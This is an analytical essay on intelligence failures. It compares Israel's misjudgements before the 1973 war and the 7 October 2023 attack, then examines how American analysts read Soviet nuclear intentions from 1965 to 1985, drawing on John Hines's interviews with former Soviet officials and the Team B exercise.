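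The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, also had other means of collecting information that might have settled the matter. The Commission found that he was so sure of his assessment that he was too cautious to use them. The Conception therefore affected how much evidence the Israelis gathered as well as how they interpreted it.

On the morning of Friday 5 October the analysts began to lose confidence, but in their summary they still rated the probability of war as "low", or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira reported, based on new intelligence, that the enemy would attack at 18.00, but the attack began at about 14.00.

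### A promise of warning

The warning came too late because Israel kept a small regular army and relied on reservists to fight a major war. Zeira had assured the army that he would always detect preparations for all-out war in time for an orderly call-up, and the army based its defence plans on this assurance. The Commission found that he had no grounds for such an absolute promise.

Because the army relied on the promise of advance warning, it had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold off Egypt and Syria alone after a surprise attack. On Saturday morning Meir ordered full mobilisation, and the Commission praised her for it, but the reservists had to assemble in haste. When the attack began, the armoured units on the canal had still not deployed as the existing plan required.

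The Agranat Commission blamed the 1973 surprise on rigid thinking in military intelligence. No other body in Israel assessed intelligence, so the cabinet, the defence minister and the chief of staff all received the same estimate. Uri Bar-Joseph puts more emphasis on the people involved and less on Egyptian secrecy and deception. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), which he wrote with Arie Kruglanski, traces the surprise to a strong need for closure among senior intelligence officers.

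There is good evidence for Bar-Joseph's view. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence warned of the danger and Zeira ignored them. This disagreement within one organisation suggests that the evidence alone did not force the mistake. But Zeira had been in his post for only a year, and he had inherited the Conception. Arye Shalev, who had run research since 1967, told the Commission that he was flexible about the Conception, but the Commission found that his assessments had never departed from it. Zeira's personality helps to explain why he was so hard to persuade in October, but the branch had settled on its view before he arrived.

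The Commission recommended removing Elazar from his post, along with Zeira, Shalev and two other intelligence officers. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* identifies those two as the head of the Egyptian department and the chief intelligence officer of the Southern Command. The Commission cleared Dayan of direct responsibility because he had followed his professional advisers. In a 1980 interview described by Al-Monitor (2013), Yitzhak Rabin recalled that, as a minister at the time, he had refused to accept conclusions that blamed the army and spared the politicians. The politicians could fairly say that they had seen only one estimate, but they had also let one organisation keep producing all the estimates.

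### The belief that Hamas wanted calm

After eleven days of fighting with Hamas in May 2021, the Israeli army believed it had inflicted significant losses and deterred the group from major action, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Intelligence officers regarded Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, as a pragmatist who did not want a major escalation, according to a summary of the army's findings by FDD (2025), an American research institute. Israel tried to keep Gaza quiet through ceasefire agreements and humanitarian concessions, and let in cash from Qatar. The reasoning was that Hamas had something to lose and knew it would lose a war.

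The army published its main inquiries into the attack in February 2025. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the inquiries concluded the 2021 fighting had made Hamas more confident and reinforced its belief that Israel was weak. Hamas had been preparing for war since 2016.

Israeli officers had relied heavily on Hamas's restraint, but this was poor evidence of its intentions because Hamas would have stayed quiet whether it was deterred or hiding a planned attack. Hamas systematically used deception to strengthen the impression that it wanted calm, according to the inquiry's findings in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The inquiry also found that Israeli intelligence had become less familiar with Hamas's culture, religion, language and history, which would have made the deception harder to detect.

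### How Israeli officers read the attack plan

Israel also had Hamas's plan. The Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, learned as early as 2018 that Hamas had a plan to invade Israel from Gaza, but did not consider it a realistic threat. This was the main conclusion of the agency's inquiry, reported by Michigan Public (2025). In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a more detailed version, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". It described how Hamas would overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack bases and communities near the border.

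Most of the senior officers who discussed the document took it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, an account of the evidence before a later review panel. Hamas had already held exercises in taking over bases and communities. Two or three relatively junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as "V.", e-mailed senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

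The senior officers took the absence of an attack as evidence that Hamas did not intend one, when Hamas had only postponed it. Their reading had some basis, because armed groups write plans that they never use, and Hamas had apparently left this one unused for five years. But investigators later learned that Hamas had come close to attacking at least twice in 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence had noticed nothing.

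Hamas's leaders also disagreed about the attack. Raad Saad, the commander who turned Sinwar's ideas into a detailed plan, opposed carrying it out. He argued that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the head of the military wing, overruled him, and he lost his post. Israeli analysts who thought an attack would be ruinous for Hamas therefore agreed with Saad, but they wrongly assumed that this prospect would deter Sinwar.

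Several officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack also did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. Knowing this would have made the plan look more serious, because a plan that Hamas has improved over four years is better evidence of a settled aim than a newly discovered document. Sources familiar with the discussions told Ynet that senior commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known this history. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he heard of the plan only after the war had begun, although he had earlier headed both military intelligence and the Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza.

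### Troops for a raid

Commanders planned the border's defence on the assumption that any attack from Gaza would be small. Zitun reports that the Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers infiltrating at two places, while Ynet reports that it was several dozen at six to eight places. About 5,000 crossed on 7 October. They and those who attacked with them killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

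A Southern Command document of November 2022 devoted one of its roughly sixty pages to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Commanders considered Hamas's rockets the main danger from Gaza, so most intelligence work focused on them. They trusted the new border barrier and stationed fewer troops behind it. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the border force on the morning of the attack was the minimum required for everyday threats. The air force had no plan for repelling a mass ground assault.

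Army intelligence again assumed that it would have warning before Hamas started a war, and nobody discussed calling up reserves. During the night of 6–7 October, Hamas showed signs of preparing to launch rockets and its men disappeared into tunnels, but Israeli officers did not treat this as a serious warning.

Yaron Finkelman had considered almost exactly this situation in July 2022, when he headed the army's operations division. He had concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it passed off its preparations as a drill, or if the Israelis thought it had raised its alert because it feared an Israeli attack. He ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nothing came of them. By October 2023 he led the Southern Command. At 3 a.m. on the day of the attack he explained Hamas's activity in the same two ways, according to a report by the journalist Ronen Bergman that Zitun recounts.

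### What remains in dispute

One dispute is over whether anyone warned of Hamas's attack. The army's inquiry stated that nobody had detected any sign of it in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This can be true only in the narrow sense that V. and a few others did not name the day. They did say that Hamas could carry out the plan, and they repeated some of their warnings in the weeks before it did. The same inquiry counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war.

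Responsibility within the army is also unsettled. The February 2025 inquiries held no individual responsible, though the army took disciplinary steps against senior officers later that year. It also appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate its handling of the plan. Numa's preliminary conclusions became public in July 2026. Israel had accumulated information about the plan since 2016 and 2017, and the belief that Hamas was deterred had persisted under three chiefs of staff, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*. Numa said the army had failed to realise that it did not understand Hamas. He was amazed that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

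In October 2026 Oren Solomon, a reserve general who had helped lead the army's investigations, complained that Numa's panel had still not published its findings after ten months. In an interview reported by Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*, he claimed that the panel was withholding them because they would embarrass Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when Israel first found the plan and was now running for prime minister. He also named Eyal Zamir, the current chief of staff and a former head of the Southern Command. Solomon was speaking shortly before an election and offered no proof of the motive, but Zamir did appoint the panel that was to judge a period when he had held one of the main commands.

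The largest dispute is over the role of the politicians, whom the army's inquiries did not examine. Ynet reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard about the plan in 2018. According to Zitun, Netanyahu ordered the army three months before the attack to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah in Lebanon and the West Bank, and to calm the Gaza front. The army's findings also criticise the policy of letting money into Gaza. Avigdor Liberman, a political rival of Netanyahu's, resigned as defence minister over those payments in 2018. He calls them a policy of surrender and claims that he warned Netanyahu in 2016 of a large Hamas attack, according to The Tribune's *We will establish a state commission of inquiry* (2026).

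State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman, who audits the government, had meant to examine both politicians and officers. In June 2026 he said that a High Court decision had frozen eight of his reports, four of them on the core of the failure. He added that some of the petitioners had offered to accept the reports if he left out the chapters on responsibility, according to Arutz Sheva's *מבקר המדינה* (2026). Later that month the court ruled against how he had handled the reports.

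Netanyahu opposed a state commission like Agranat's, arguing that it would be biased against him, and proposed a committee chosen by politicians instead. On 25 November, after the October 2026 election, parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for a five-member state commission. The bill still had to pass three more votes. The commission would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war (Benson, 2026, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*). Eisenkot's own bloc proposed the bill, even though that period includes his time as chief of staff.

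### Did 2023 repeat 1973?

Center for Israel Education (2025) lists six findings from the army's February 2025 inquiry into the 2023 attack, and says that the Agranat Commission had already made three of them after the 1973 war: Israel underestimated the enemy's intentions and capabilities, missed warnings and was unprepared. A fourth, that the army did not review its own assessments critically, resembles the commission's complaint that the intelligence branch had no competitor. The findings about surveillance technology and political accountability were new.

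Most surprise attacks look similar when described in general terms, but the reasoning behind these two mistakes was quite different. In 1973, analysts inferred Egypt's intentions from a capability it lacked. In 2023, according to the army's inquiry, they focused too much on what Hamas wanted and too little on what it could do. An analyst who had learned from 1973 to think harder about the enemy's aims could still have been misled in 2023, because the accepted view of Hamas's aims was wrong.

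The warnings also differed. In 1973 Israeli leaders discussed the danger urgently in the last days, and Meir mobilised the reserves a few hours before the attack. In 2023 nobody in authority expected an attack, and the army concluded that this surprise was worse than the one in 1973. Bar-Joseph thinks there was also much less dissent in 2023. Zeira overruled people who saw the danger in 1973, whereas in 2023 most of military intelligence was wrong, which Bar-Joseph attributes to an "intolerable conformity". This may be a little harsh, because analysts had less to disagree about in the last days before the 2023 attack. Two armies had massed in the open in 1973, while Hamas needed only a few thousand men who already lived near the border. That excuses the analysts less for the preceding five years, when they had Hamas's plan.

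Israelis still remembered the misjudgement of 1973 when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The army had created devil's advocate units after the 1973 war, and Milshtein recalls that senior defence officials said in speeches shortly before the 2023 attack that intelligence work had fundamentally changed. In the weeks before the attack, the Southern Command set up red teams to challenge the belief that Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed that Sinwar was a pragmatist who did not want escalation.

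The two failures were most alike in their planning. Both times the army kept too few troops ready to stop a major attack because it was sure it would have time to bring up more. The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the 1973 war, and an extensive one on the Friday, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. That would have disrupted Israel for a few days. Protection against Jericho Wall would have been harder to justify, since the army would have had to keep extra troops on the Gaza border for years against an attack its intelligence officers did not expect.

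## How well did American analysts read Soviet nuclear intentions from 1965 to 1985?

Egypt and Hamas eventually revealed their intentions by attacking, but the Soviet Union never attacked the United States, so American analysts could argue for decades about what its nuclear weapons were for. When the Cold War ended, John Hines went to Moscow to ask the people who had planned and built the Soviet arsenal. He was a former US Army officer who had spent about nine years among the government's analysts in Washington and taken part in their arguments.

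Earlier disputes had mostly been about numbers. In December 1957, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the actual number at four. Satellite photographs ended mistakes on that scale, but they could not show why the Soviet Union went from 209 of these missiles ready to launch in 1965 to about 1,450 by 1971. Garthoff writes that analysts of the period thought it prudent to lean towards the worst plausible case and rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to what the United States did.

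### The interviews

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) gave the Pentagon an analysis and a volume of interview records. Hines did the research for BDM, a contractor working for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and used the same interviews in a University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). The two works agree because they share their evidence, so neither independently confirms the other.

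The record covers 22 Soviet witnesses and seven Americans. The Soviets included General Staff officers, commanders and engineers from the missile forces, directors of research institutes, and Communist Party officials who supervised the defence industry. Hines relied most on General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff and directed the writing of its three-volume work on strategy. The Americans included former defence secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown, as well as Zbigniew Brzezinski.

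For each disputed question, such as whether the Soviets expected to win a nuclear war, Hines set out what American analysts had written at the time, including in declassified summaries of the 1976 and 1983 National Intelligence Estimates, and what the American officials told him in late 1991 they had believed. He then compared both with the Soviet answers and judged who had been closest.

He tried to ask each Soviet witness the same questions in private, and went back to the best informed over several years. But some witnesses were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups. Many disliked tape recorders, so some of the records are summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory.

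Hines could not use the relevant Soviet archives because almost everything after 1963 remained closed. He depended on elderly men's memories of events up to thirty years earlier, and retired generals have an obvious motive for saying that they never meant to start a war. Lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy and a formerly restricted military journal support much of what they told him. However, the witnesses contradicted each other on some points. Two said that the Soviet Union had deployed Dead Hand, a system for launching missiles automatically if an attack killed the leadership, and two others said that it had not.

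Hines also checked the testimony against what he had learned as an analyst. That check is less reliable because he already had firm opinions about which of his colleagues had been wrong.

### What most analysts got right

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) emphasises the mistakes, but Hines himself concludes that most American analysts and officials understood the main points. They knew that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war, doubted that their country would survive one, and hoped to fight any war in Europe with conventional weapons for as long as possible. They also knew that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war if they failed to deter one.

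Soviet testimony on these points is fairly consistent. In 1968 Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed the leading missile research institute, told a Defence Ministry council that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. By the early 1980s the General Staff thought a war in Europe might stay conventional throughout.

Many Americans also recognised that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority. Danilevich and others admitted this to Hines but explained it as a search for safety. Soviet planners measured nuclear strength by the number of weapons, their explosive power and their accuracy. By their calculations, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Since one side could gain so much from better technology, the planners did not expect any balance to last and thought they could be secure only if they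 were ahead.

Some American analysts were too optimistic in thinking that the Soviets had accepted parity (rough equality) or even mutually assured destruction, the idea that both sides are safer if neither can protect itself from the other's missiles. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union never saw its own vulnerability as desirable.

More often, American analysts erred by exaggerating Soviet aggressiveness. From about 1975 to 1985, a small but influential group argued that the Soviet Union was ready to start a nuclear war and expected to win it. Some officials also believed that Soviet commanders would quickly turn a nuclear war in Europe into a global one, but Hines found no plan to do so.

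Soviet leaders threatened to answer even a single nuclear weapon with a massive strike. Whether they would have done so was much debated, but the leaders themselves may not have decided, in which case American analysts could not have discovered what they intended. Hines asked Vitalii Kataev, who had worked for 18 years in the Party department that supervised the defence industry, what the leaders would have done if three American missiles had hit remote military targets. After a long pause Kataev replied, "I just don't know."

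### Missiles built to keep factories busy

Hines thinks almost every American observer underestimated the influence of the Soviet defence industry. According to his witnesses, the factories often decided what to supply, whereas Americans generally assumed that the armed forces decided what they needed and the factories supplied it.

From 1965 the Soviet government reorganised arms production into eight to ten ministries, each formally equal to the Ministry of Defence. Their ministers and designers had most of the technical expertise, as well as allies in the Party and in the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated production. Leonid Brezhnev came from the same circles and avoided decisions that would upset any powerful group, whereas his predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, had been willing to cancel whole classes of weapons. By the mid-1970s Brezhnev was too ill to lead.

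In 1976 Dmitry Ustinov, who had long supervised the defence industry for the Party, became defence minister. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that the military felt it "had been taken over by the enemy". General Gelii Batenin, in an interview recorded by Hines and colleagues, described a quarrel between Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff. Ogarkov thought the armed forces should decide which weapons the country made and how many, while Ustinov thought this was up to the Defence Council (a small group of leaders) and the Military-Industrial Commission. By 1982 they were on such bad terms that Ustinov went to Ogarkov's deputy instead.

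Kataev remembered the director of a missile plant asking Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. The director said, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" and Ustinov took them.

Rival design bureaus caused a similar problem. When two developed missiles for the same job, the government usually put both into production so that neither would lose out. One general from the missile forces said the country had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service at once. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had run missile tests, repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he worried about unemployment.

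The surplus missiles went into storage. An analyst from the missile forces' research institute later wrote that, according to studies from 1979, storage held ten times as many missiles as the forces needed for alert duty. Kataev said the Soviet Union had as many as eight full loads of some naval missiles per submarine, when one and a half would have been enough.

American analysts could see many of the missiles but had no access to these conversations. They assumed that the military had ordered the weapons, so they looked for a military purpose behind each one. They took the variety of missiles as evidence of many carefully planned missions. From the missiles without silos, they inferred that the Soviets meant to reload and fire again during a long nuclear war, and they projected the size of this supposed reserve in the 1983 national estimate. They saw short-range nuclear missiles as a sign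 of interest in limited nuclear war, although the General Staff had generally opposed deploying them. Together, the weapons seemed to reveal a strategy for fighting and winning a nuclear war.

The surplus of weapons was poor evidence that the Soviet Union was planning for a long nuclear war, because it might also have accumulated if the country was unable to close weapons factories. Hines thinks most analysts never seriously considered that the Soviet Union might be much more aggressive in building weapons than in planning to use them.

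He does not blame the analysts for missing the industrialists' power, which he says they could not reasonably have known about. This may be too generous, since his own survey of the literature mentions specialists who had suggested by 1984 that the Soviets built several similar missiles to keep rival design bureaus in business. Analysts could have told their readers that this was possible, even though they could not have proved it.

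Burr and Savranskaya report that Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment and sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had determined the size of Soviet forces. There is good reason to doubt it, since General Staff officers disliked the industrialists and had a motive to blame them for a ruinous arms race. But Kataev and some of the other critics had worked on the industrial side, so they had less reason to invent such stories.

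Soviet institutions outside industry also wanted more weapons. Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet economist, worked on a project around 1971 that estimated the United States could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilising. Officials used this estimate to justify building up Soviet forces in the 1970s and 1980s. Political leaders also wanted superiority. Industry therefore explains the duplication and surplus better than it explains why the Soviet Union wanted such a large arsenal.

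### The meeting near Yalta

In the summer of 1969, 50 to 60 people attended a Defence Council meeting near Yalta to draw up a 15-year plan for weapons. They had to choose between two new intercontinental missiles, which Hines identifies as the West's SS-17 and SS-19. The designer Vladimir Chelomei offered six warheads on each missile and thought protecting the launchers was not worth the cost. His rival, Mikhail Yangel, offered only four but a better chance of surviving an attack.

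Marshal Andrei Grechko, then defence minister, supported Chelomei, as did most of the military. Grechko wanted as many warheads as possible and preferred to destroy the enemy's missiles before they could leave the ground. He thought that preparing to absorb a first blow would repeat 1941. Ustinov and most of the chief designers preferred Yangel's missile. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that they were really choosing a military doctrine. If the Soviet Union wanted to deter an American first strike, it needed missiles that could survive one and hit back.

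Brezhnev was upset that his ministers had not settled the matter before the meeting. He told Ustinov and Keldysh to draft a decision, and they proposed building both missiles. The council also accepted Keldysh's argument about survivability. When an official came to Grechko's country house to collect his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for several hours. He eventually signed, but then spent years delaying the mobile missiles and stronger silos that the new doctrine required.

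By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had both the large arsenal Grechko had wanted and much of the protection Keldysh had wanted. These forces had come partly from a compromise between men who disagreed about what the missiles were for, but many American analysts thought they reflected a single plan for surviving and winning a nuclear war.

The meeting also shows that industry was not solely to blame, since the military favoured the missile with more warheads and most of the chief designers favoured the other one. Hines's account rests mainly on two witnesses, Mozzhorin and an aide to Ustinov, who were both on the side that won the argument over doctrine.

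### When is a missile silo destroyed?

American and Soviet analysts also misread each other because they measured the effects of nuclear weapons differently. Soviet planners counted a missile as destroyed if nobody could launch it within a few hours, while American planners wanted lasting damage that a satellite could confirm.

In the mid-1960s the Soviet General Staff placed real missiles in silos and set off buried conventional explosives nearby to simulate nuclear blasts at ground level. The silo doors often jammed. In some soils, a shock from a kilometre away could push an entire silo three metres out of the ground. Soviet analysts calculated that an air burst was only 15 to 25 percent as effective as a ground burst. The Americans nevertheless planned air bursts, which were better at demolishing the doors.

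Soviet analysts then studied satellite photographs of American missile silos, which had rather light covers and stood close to each other and to their control centres. By Soviet standards the silos could not survive an attack. The General Staff assumed that the Americans had done similar tests and knew this, so it concluded that they must intend to fire the missiles first. For the next two decades Soviet officials routinely called the missiles first-strike weapons.

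In the late 1960s, American silos could withstand about ten times as much blast pressure as Soviet ones. But Soviet experts still rated the American missile system as less reliable, because they also considered electronic damage, the control centres and whether the missile would launch after an attack. In addition to photographs, they had intelligence about the American war plan, according to one missile expert who spoke to Hines. That plan did include an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack.

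Most Americans made a corresponding mistake by not realising how worried the Soviets were about their own silos, because they used a different measure. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had cut the time needed to launch a missile from 20 or 30 minutes to about one minute. Many Americans took this as preparation for a first strike. According to Hines, the Soviets mainly wanted to be able to launch under attack, after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. A faster launch helps with either plan, so analysts could not tell from it which one the Soviets had.

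The two sides also disagreed about how much blast it takes to kill a person. Soviet scientists used a threshold of 7 pounds per square inch, based partly on experiments with dogs, while American scientists used an average of 40. Soviet planners therefore expected far more deaths on a nuclear battlefield. In one model from the early 1970s, using 2 percent of the available weapons stopped all military operations for two days. American analysts who relied on their own figures could easily overestimate how useful Soviet generals thought nuclear weapons would be in an offensive.

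The Party leadership rejected this model's conclusions and ordered new nuclear weapons for Europe. An American who saw the new weapons arrive could not have known that the General Staff doubted their value.

### How analysts chose their evidence

Hines can excuse analysts for not knowing about Soviet blast tests or the quarrel near Yalta, but he is much harsher about those who treated ambiguous evidence as clear.

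Many American analysts refused to believe that Soviet leaders seriously disagreed with each other. When they found conflicting statements, they accepted the one that fitted their expectations and dismissed the others as propaganda. Grechko and Keldysh really did want different things, though the analysts' suspicion was understandable because Soviet propagandists sometimes staged debates. An analyst who read only Grechko's speeches would have expected a first strike. Knowing only about the 1969 decision, an analyst would have missed how many officers still hoped to pre-empt an American attack.

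In the early 1980s, some analysts also quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were current policy, although Soviet strategy had since changed a great deal. In the 1960s Soviet planners intended to use ground bursts for about 80 percent of their strikes, but they had given up ground bursts by the late 1970s. They accepted launch under attack in principle in 1969, but did not have the equipment for it until the mid-1970s at the earliest. Hines allows that an old quotation can disprove a claim that the Soviets never held some view, but it cannot show that they still held that view twenty years later.

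Hines thinks the most damaging problem was that when Americans argued about Soviet intentions, they were really arguing about their own strategy. Some wanted the United States to prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war, while others thought preparing was pointless because nobody could meaningfully survive one. Officials who wanted to prepare were reluctant to say so, since they might alarm the American public and give the Soviets useful propaganda. It was easier to argue that the Soviets were already preparing. Likewise, people who wanted the United States to rely on deterrence alone tended to conclude that the Soviets were relying on it alone too.

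A senior American strategist who had helped write national estimates admitted to Hines that he and others had used the image of the Soviets as ready for nuclear war to embarrass policymakers. They were frustrated that these policymakers would not consider what to do if deterrence failed.

American analysts' favourite term for Soviet doctrine was "war-fighting", but Hines says Soviet writers had no such term. Some American translators used it for *voina*, which means "war", and colleagues who knew no Russian took it for a Soviet concept. Comparing the two countries' published writing was also unfair, because generals wrote most of what the Soviets published about war, while American political scientists and lawyers wrote about how to prevent it. American war plans and Soviet leaders' private fears, such as Brezhnev's distress during a 1972 exercise, were secret.

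Soviet translators made a similar mistake. They translated American "deterrence" as *ustrashenie*, which means frightening someone, but used *sderzhivanie*, or restraint, for Soviet deterrence. American speeches meant to reassure therefore sounded like threats in Russian.

In the early 1980s Hines wanted to refute colleagues who thought the Soviets would use nuclear weapons almost casually, so he overemphasised how well they were preparing for conventional war. Some officials concluded that the Soviets were planning to start such a war, which Hines did not believe. He realised his work had had this effect only when he saw others using it to portray Soviet generals as warmongers.

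His explanation for the whole dispute is harder to establish because it depends largely on his own experience and one unnamed strategist's admission. A person's view of American strategy might influence how they read the Soviets, but the reverse could also be true. Anyone who sincerely believed that the Soviets were preparing to win a nuclear war would want the United States to prepare as well.

### Team B

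In 1976 the director of central intelligence invited a group of outside experts to examine the secret evidence on Soviet strategic forces and write a rival estimate. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B. The organisers chose its members for their view of the Soviet Union, which was more pessimistic than that of the regular analysts.

The excerpts in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) first criticise government analysts for relying too much on data from satellites and other technical sources and neglecting what the Soviets wrote and said about strategy. According to Team B, the analysts filled the gap by mirror-imaging, assuming that the Soviets, like Americans, thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide. Team B also accuses them of considering each weapons programme separately, which hid the scale of the whole build-up, and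 of playing down threats that might upset arms control talks.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded". It thought that these leaders were seeking the greatest superiority they could get, that they believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they would take more risks as their strength grew. It warned that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

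Judged by Hines's interviews, Team B was right about several things its critics doubted, including that the Soviets were seeking superiority and that they did not see deterring a war and being ready to fight one as alternatives. Team B also rejected the idea that Soviet weapons programmes were mainly a reaction to American ones. Hines agrees about the number of weapons, but he thinks the Soviets were often copying the Americans when they introduced new technology.

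Team B was wrong about why the Soviets behaved as they did. It attributed the build-up to a determined strategy and missed the role of factory managers and compromises. Hines's witnesses did not expect a meaningful victory. They also said Soviet leaders felt no more secure in the early 1980s, when they were ahead by some measures, because they still believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

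Team B also made a mirror-imaging mistake. It inferred Soviet strategy from Soviet weapons, which assumes that the Soviet armed forces ordered what they needed, much as American forces would have done. Hines goes further and argues that Team B's picture of the Soviet Union described the strategy its members wanted for the United States.

Team B still has defenders. The *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, introducing the excerpts, argues that official estimates had become unrealistic by the late 1970s and that the exercise changed how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. It considers mirror-imaging and judging weapons one at a time to be lasting problems. These criticisms of method are fair, and Team B started from a better question, but its conclusion about nuclear war was worse. Hines himself accepts that the Soviet arsenal was dangerous whatever its origins, and that American officials were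 probably prudent to respond to it.

However, a group chosen for its pessimism could not do much to test whether pessimism was justified. Several members, including Pipes, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, later joined the Reagan administration, so their views reached policymakers directly.

### Did senior officials judge better than analysts?

Yarhi-Milo did not settle whether leaders or intelligence agencies read an adversary more accurately. Hines thinks senior American officials did better than the analysts. In his view, the claim that the Soviet Union was eager for nuclear war came mainly from a few vocal analysts, and those officials mostly ignored it.

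He attributes this to how Schlesinger, Brown and Brzezinski worked. They thought the analysis they received was of mixed quality, looked at some of the data themselves, and listened to the few Soviet specialists they trusted. They were also more willing to imagine that Soviet leaders might hesitate. Brown, for example, thought that even if Soviet military doctrine called for pre-emption, the political leaders might refuse to order it.

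Analysts also tended, usually without realising it, to write what they thought their superiors expected. Early in the Reagan administration, analysts did write assessments saying that the Soviets feared American missiles and wanted to avoid nuclear war in Europe. Few of these reached the White House, and especially few from the Defense Department, because people lower down expected them to be unwelcome.

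The comparison is biased in the officials' favour, though. Hines judged analysts by what they had written during the Cold War, but officials largely by what they told him in late 1991, when everyone knew it had ended peacefully. The officials may have remembered themselves as calmer than they were. Only seven Americans took part, and they disagreed with each other. Brown thought the Soviets had accepted parity, while Schlesinger correctly thought they had not.

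Hines's praise also applies mostly to the officials of the late 1960s and 1970s. He thinks some of their successors in the 1980s knew less about the Soviet Union and were less sceptical of what they read. Because the earlier officials had quietly ignored the bad analysis, most managers in the intelligence agencies never learned that it needed correcting.

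## How does a wrong assumption about the enemy enter a war plan?

Commanders rarely read a whole intelligence estimate. Their staffs summarise it, often cutting the doubts first. The summary then becomes a planning assumption, which planners use to decide how many troops to send, by which roads and with how much fuel. Their choices also affect which signs of trouble officers look for later. By the time contrary evidence arrives, the army may already be on the move, and the belief is harder to change. In Israel before 1973, an intelligence chief's promise of early warning became part of the army's defence plan in this way.

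### From several hours to twelve minutes

Before Hines interviewed Soviet planners in Moscow, he had seen his own analysis cut down as it passed up the American chain of command. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could hit any part of Europe within minutes. It was also reorganising its air and ground forces to concentrate more conventional fire. New formations called operational manoeuvre groups would break into NATO's rear and destroy headquarters, supplies and battlefield nuclear weapons. Pentagon planners had to decide which forces NATO needed, so they asked the intelligence agencies what the new missiles and the reorganisation were for.

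The agencies had trouble answering because one set of analysts studied strategic nuclear forces, including the SS-20, and another studied conventional war in Europe. When their managers finally made them compare their work, they disagreed. Hines and his colleagues thought the Soviets wanted the SS-20 to deter NATO from using nuclear weapons while the Warsaw Pact won a conventional war. Analysts who believed the Soviets planned for nuclear war thought the conventional attack was meant to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons first, so that the Soviets could then use their own at less risk. Hines could not see why the Soviets would provoke American nuclear strikes on their homeland if they were already winning.

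Both camps wanted new American Pershing II missiles in Europe. But Hines also wanted NATO to strengthen its conventional forces, which he thought the other camp neglected.

Over four months he and his colleagues briefed almost all of NATO's senior commanders. General Bernard Rogers, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, heard them in many sessions of several hours each. Rogers already feared that if war came, he would have to ask in as few as three days for permission to use nuclear weapons, and he understood that using them would be self-destructive. He used the analysis to press NATO's sixteen members to spend more on conventional defence.

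Rogers then recommended the briefing to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who asked for the same briefing. According to Hines, defence intelligence managers put him through scripted rehearsals that removed the substance of his argument. They told him to answer questions very briefly, preferably with "yes" or "no". The Joint Chiefs got a twelve-minute briefing. At the end the chairman said, "I don't understand what Bernie [Rogers] is so excited about."

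The Joint Chiefs could reach a wrong conclusion without being told anything false. To judge an argument that linked missiles, the reorganisation of armies and Soviet fears of nuclear war, they needed to hear the evidence for those links.

Hines is the only witness to this story, and he was on the losing side. The managers might have said they were keeping an unproven theory from the country's most senior officers. Rogers was also easy to persuade, since the analysis supported spending he already wanted. But Hines's later interviews support his main point, that the Soviet General Staff hoped to keep a war in Europe conventional.

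He does not think such distortions changed American decisions much. Soviet leaders were so afraid of nuclear war that American leaders had a wider margin for error than they knew. He thinks the bad estimates could still have misled them in an extreme crisis, when they would have had little time to ask for a longer briefing.

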